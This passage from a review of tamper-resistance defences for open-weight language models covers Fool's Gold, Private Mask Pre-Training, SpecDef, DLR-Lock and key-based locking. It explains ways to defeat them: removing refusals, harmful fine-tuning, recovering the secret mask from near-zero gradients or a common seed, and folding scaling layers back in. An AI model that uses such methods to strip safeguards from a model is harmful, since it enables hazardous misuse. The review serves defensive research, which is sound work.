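Removing refusals is a single change to the weights, so a defender can predict the resulting model fairly well. Fine-tuning has no such fixed end point. This probably explains why simulating the attack controls the model's behaviour so reliably here, while the effect of CTRAP's simulated step fades over thousands of real ones.

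In the main tests, seven of eight models met the success criteria that Russinovich set in advance. Between 51% and 90% of their answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same attack. An AI model judged the flaws, and when a human expert checked a sample, the estimated increase over undefended models fell by about half. A persistent attacker recovered fully usable answers to 8.3% of the test prompts from one protected model and 62.5% from another.

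Fine-tuning on unverified hazardous answers substantially weakened Fool's Gold. Russinovich leaves fine-tuning on verified instructions out of scope, because anyone who has those instructions already has the information the defence is meant to withhold. To protect against fine-tuning as well, a model's owner would have to combine Fool's Gold with a defence designed for that purpose, and most of those tested in 2026 failed.

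Fool's Gold could also mislead people who have done nothing wrong. Modified copies of popular models appear online within days of release, and someone who downloads one may not know that its refusals have been removed. Russinovich found signs that the errors extended beyond hazardous requests. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the share of correct answers about ordinary laboratory protocols fell by about ten percentage points after the attack.

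## Pre-training with a secret mask, 2026

CTRAP, SDD and SEAM all require the developer to name a harm and collect examples of it. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and two other universities, published Private Mask Pre-Training (PMP), which does not target a specific domain. It is designed to make all fine-tuning work poorly, except for people who have a secret supplied by the developer. Older key-based locks controlled who could run a model, but anyone can run a model trained with PMP.

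The secret is a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight that pre-training changed and a 0 for each weight it did not change. The developer has to choose the mask at the start of pre-training, so PMP cannot protect a finished model.

### Finding the mask and training inside it

PMP builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, a 2018 proposal that a large network contains a smaller set of weights that could learn about as well by itself. Later research found that such sets can show up early in training. The developer proceeds as follows:

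1. Start from random weights and train briefly on a small sample of the data, for up to 500 steps.
2. At each step, rank all the weights by the size of their gradients and mark the top 70%.
3. Compare the marked set with the one from the step before, by dividing the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. Stop once this ratio has stayed at 0.99 or above for five steps.
4. Fix the set and run the full pre-training, updating only the marked weights. The other 30% keep their random starting values.
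5. Publish all the weights as an ordinary model, and keep the mask private.

Suppose the set holds 7 weights out of 10 and one of them is replaced by another between steps. Then 6 weights are in both sets and 8 are in at least one, so the ratio is 0.75. In a model with 1.1 billion weights, the set holds 770 million, and a ratio of 0.99 allows about 3.9 million of them to be replaced.

The frozen weights keep their random values but still take part in every calculation, so the trained weights learn to work around them. Users therefore need all the weights to run the model. A fine-tuner without the mask will normally update every weight, including the frozen ones that the rest of the network has adapted to, while someone with the mask can leave those alone.

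### What the theory claims

At the end of pre-training, no small change to the trained weights lowers the loss, but a change to the frozen ones might. Wang and colleagues assume that the loss is fairly flat in the trained directions and curves upwards in the frozen ones. They then claim that after one small fine-tuning step of size η without the mask,

expected pre-training loss after ≥ loss before + c·η²

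where c is a positive constant, as long as the step moves some frozen weights. Fine-tuning would thus damage what the model learned in pre-training, and this damage would work against progress on the new task.

The assumptions do not imply the claim that further training on the same kind of data must raise the loss. A counterexample is a model with a trained weight a, a weight b that is frozen during pre-training, and the loss ½(a − 1)² + 2(b − 1)². Pre-training has moved a to 1 and left b at 0, so the loss is 2. The loss curves four times as steeply along b as along a, as the theory requires. One further training step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves b to 0.4 and lowers the loss to 0.72.

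The error lies in a term proportional to the learning rate η. Wang and colleagues concede that this term has "no guaranteed sign", and when η is small it outweighs the η² curvature term. In the example, at η = 0.001, it lowers the loss by 0.016, while the curvature term raises it by only 0.00003.

The paper also defines the gain from fine-tuning as the fall in pre-training loss, whereas a fine-tuner wants a lower loss on the new task. By this definition, an ordinary model at the minimum of its pre-training loss would also count as non-fine-tunable, because it cannot lower that loss any further.

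Some evidence supports the assumption about curvature. The loss stayed low when the researchers moved only the weights in the trained set in a random direction, but it rose steeply almost at once when they moved all the weights in a random direction. However, a fine-tuner follows the gradient, which may avoid the steep directions.

### Results on two small models

The researchers pre-trained GPT-2 and a copy of the 1.1-billion-weight TinyLlama design from scratch, with and without PMP. They fine-tuned each version on GLUE, a collection of language tests such as judging whether a film review is positive. The table shows the average of the nine accuracy scores they report.

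| Model and fine-tuning method | Before, ordinary | Before, PMP | After, ordinary | After, PMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, LoRA | 42.1% | 42.0% | 54.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-2, all weights | 42.1% | 42.0% | 51.2% | 44.2% |
| TinyLlama, LoRA | 38.4% | 42.2% | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| TinyLlama, all weights | 38.4% | 42.2% | 68.6% | 59.6% |

PMP lowered scores after unauthorized fine-tuning by seven to nine points on average. For TinyLlama, the gap was widest on QNLI, a test of whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The fully fine-tuned model reached 79.4% without PMP and 63.8% with it. On a paraphrase test, the gap was only two points. For GPT-2 after full fine-tuning, the gap on QNLI was less than one point, and the widest gap, nearly 18 points, was on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. Averaged over all the tests, the TinyLlama model with PMP still gained 17 points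 from full fine-tuning, compared with 30 for the ordinary one. Nobody fine-tuned a randomly initialised network for comparison, so it is unclear whether PMP removed the advantage of starting from the released weights.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the "before" columns that PMP preserves the model's abilities, but those scores are about what guessing gives, as Sakamoto and colleagues also point out. On RTE, a test with two possible answers, the ordinary GPT-2 and TinyLlama models both scored exactly 52.71%, as they would if both always gave the same answer. Two models with no ability at these tasks would also get similar scores, so the similarity doesn't show that PMP preserves abilities.

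The models were weak because their pre-training was very short. It used 20,000 updates of 32 sequences with 256 tokens each, on one GPU. That is about 164 million tokens, or 0.15 per weight. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tokens per weight for models with 180 million and 650 million weights. After pre-training of that length, freezing 30% of the weights might reduce ability by much more than these tests could detect, and the protection might be stronger or weaker.

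With a random mask of the same size, the model did about as well before fine-tuning but was easier to fine-tune. The researchers also varied the share of trained weights between 50% and 90%, using only QNLI, the test on which PMP held TinyLlama back the most. They describe this share as a continuous control over the protection, but they also report that freezing just 10% of the weights sharply cut the gains from fine-tuning and that freezing more changed little, so the effect is closer to on-or-off than continuous. They chose to train 70% of the weights as the best compromise.

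### Training longer, or finding the mask

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could close the gap by training harder. They tried three learning rates and several lengths of training, and neither higher rates nor more epochs worked. They did not test an attacker who first continues pre-training all the weights on public text, which would give the frozen weights the training they missed. With models this small, that attack would need only one GPU. They also did not measure how much training an attacker would need to succeed. Glarou and Jaggi do measure this for their own method, which suppresses a named domain during pre-training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as many medical tokens as a model protected by filtering alone.

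The PMP paper argues that an attacker could not infer the mask, but it does not test this by attempting an attack. It considers an attacker who can see the gradients but does not know the share of frozen weights or how their gradients usually differ from those of other weights. It claims that the two groups' gradients overlap too much for anyone to sort the weights one by one. However, its graph omits near-zero gradients, which, according to the caption, belong mostly to frozen weights. An attacker could therefore treat every weight with a near-zero gradient as frozen and would usually be right. It is also unrealistic to assume that an attacker would know so little, since the paper publishes the 70% setting.

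An attacker without the mask might get around PMP by switching from Adam to plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent takes tiny steps where gradients are tiny, so it might leave most of the frozen weights nearly unchanged. Nobody has tested this. In SOPHON, by contrast, Adam helped the attacker.

The weights may also reveal the mask. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest looking at their sizes or at second derivatives of the loss. Frozen weights also keep their exact starting values, which software usually generates from a short number called a seed. Anyone who guessed the seed and the initialisation method could regenerate those values and see which weights never changed. The PMP experiments used 42, one of the most common seeds. A developer could prevent this by using a long secret seed.

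### What legitimate users lose

Even with the mask, fine-tuning only partly makes up for the damage, according to Wang and colleagues, although authorized fine-tuning of the TinyLlama model matched or beat unauthorized fine-tuning on every test. An authorized user also needs a mask with one bit per weight, about 138 megabytes for this model, and cannot use LoRA in the normal way, because its add-on changes every entry of a weight matrix. If one user leaks the mask, anyone can fine-tune the model for any purpose, including a harmful one.

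Most people who fine-tune open models will never get a mask. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November, lists benefits of open weights that these people would lose, including the ability to adapt models to languages with little training data, to regional needs and to specialised professional work. Security teams can also adapt a model and run it on their own machines. PMP would hinder all of these uses as much as it hinders misuse. The GLUE tests involve only harmless tasks, so there is no direct evidence on how far PMP would hinder misuse.

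### Other ways to block all fine-tuning

Two other methods also resist fine-tuning in every domain without a secret mask. SpecDef, the method in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, multiplies parts of some weight matrices by a large factor and adds layers that cancel the change. For example, a weight of 2 might become 20,000, followed by a multiplication by 0.0001. The output stays the same, but ordinary learning rates make training diverge. With a large enough factor, training diverged at every learning rate tested on a Llama model with eight billion weights.

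An attacker who knows about SpecDef can multiply the added layers back in. The paper also proves a more general limit, which is that an attacker can reduce the factor to its k-th root by splitting a layer into k layers. A factor of one billion spread over four layers becomes about 178. Undoing SpecDef this way on a whole 360-million-weight model made the model four to ten times larger, but a training step took less than three times as long even at ten times the size. If PMP works by making the loss steep, as theorized, this limit may also apply to it.

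DLR-Lock, from Sakamoto and colleagues, exploits the memory that training needs. A network can discard its intermediate results when it is only being run, but it has to keep or recompute them during training. DLR-Lock replaces each of the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, with a chain of about 140 thin layers that imitates the block and has about as many weights. On the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3, the locked model needed at least 6.4 times as much computation to reach its best loss on Wikipedia text as the original needed to reach the same loss, and it never matched the original's best loss.

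Locking makes the model slightly worse for ordinary users. The locked model's score on general knowledge fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, and a locked eight-billion-weight version took 22% longer to process a long prompt. An attacker can turn the thin layers back into normal ones for about what the locking cost, and can then share the unlocked copy with everyone else.

### Keys and encryption

El Feghali and colleagues instead use a secret key to hide abilities in a published model. The key lists pairs of components in different layers to swap, covering about 5% of the weights. The published model behaves normally until someone applies the key, which turns the same weights into a second model with extra abilities. In one test, the researchers taught the second model 400 invented biographies. An attacker without the key then fine-tuned the public model on half of them and recovered none of the rest.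 Applying up to 90% of the key also recovered almost nothing.

This protects knowledge already in the model but does not resist fine-tuning, since the attacker's model learned its half of the biographies as fast as an ordinary one. El Feghali and colleagues found that the sizes of the weights partly reveal which ones the key moves, but an attacker still has to work out how they swap. A PMP mask lacks this added protection because its only secret is which weights are special, so a rough guess would probably help an attacker. The swapping key is also small, at about 17 kilobytes for a one-billion-weight model.

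Encryption could go further, because attackers cannot usefully fine-tune weights they can't read. But running the model puts the decrypted weights in memory, a weakness it shares with the encrypted classifiers of 2020. *LoREnc* (2026) rejects full encryption for phones and other small devices for this reason, and proposes encrypting only part of a model and its LoRA add-ons. One response is to keep the keys and the decryption inside the GPU, so that a model runs or changes only after an authorized step. People could then no longer run the model on any hardware they like, which is much of the reason to publish weights.

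Tse and colleagues call parameter-level encryption and GPU-side key management conceptually promising, but note that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of frontier models. For now, they recommend filtering hazardous material out of the training data and releasing risky models in stages. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026, giving vetted security partners access first and publishing the full weights only after safety evaluations.
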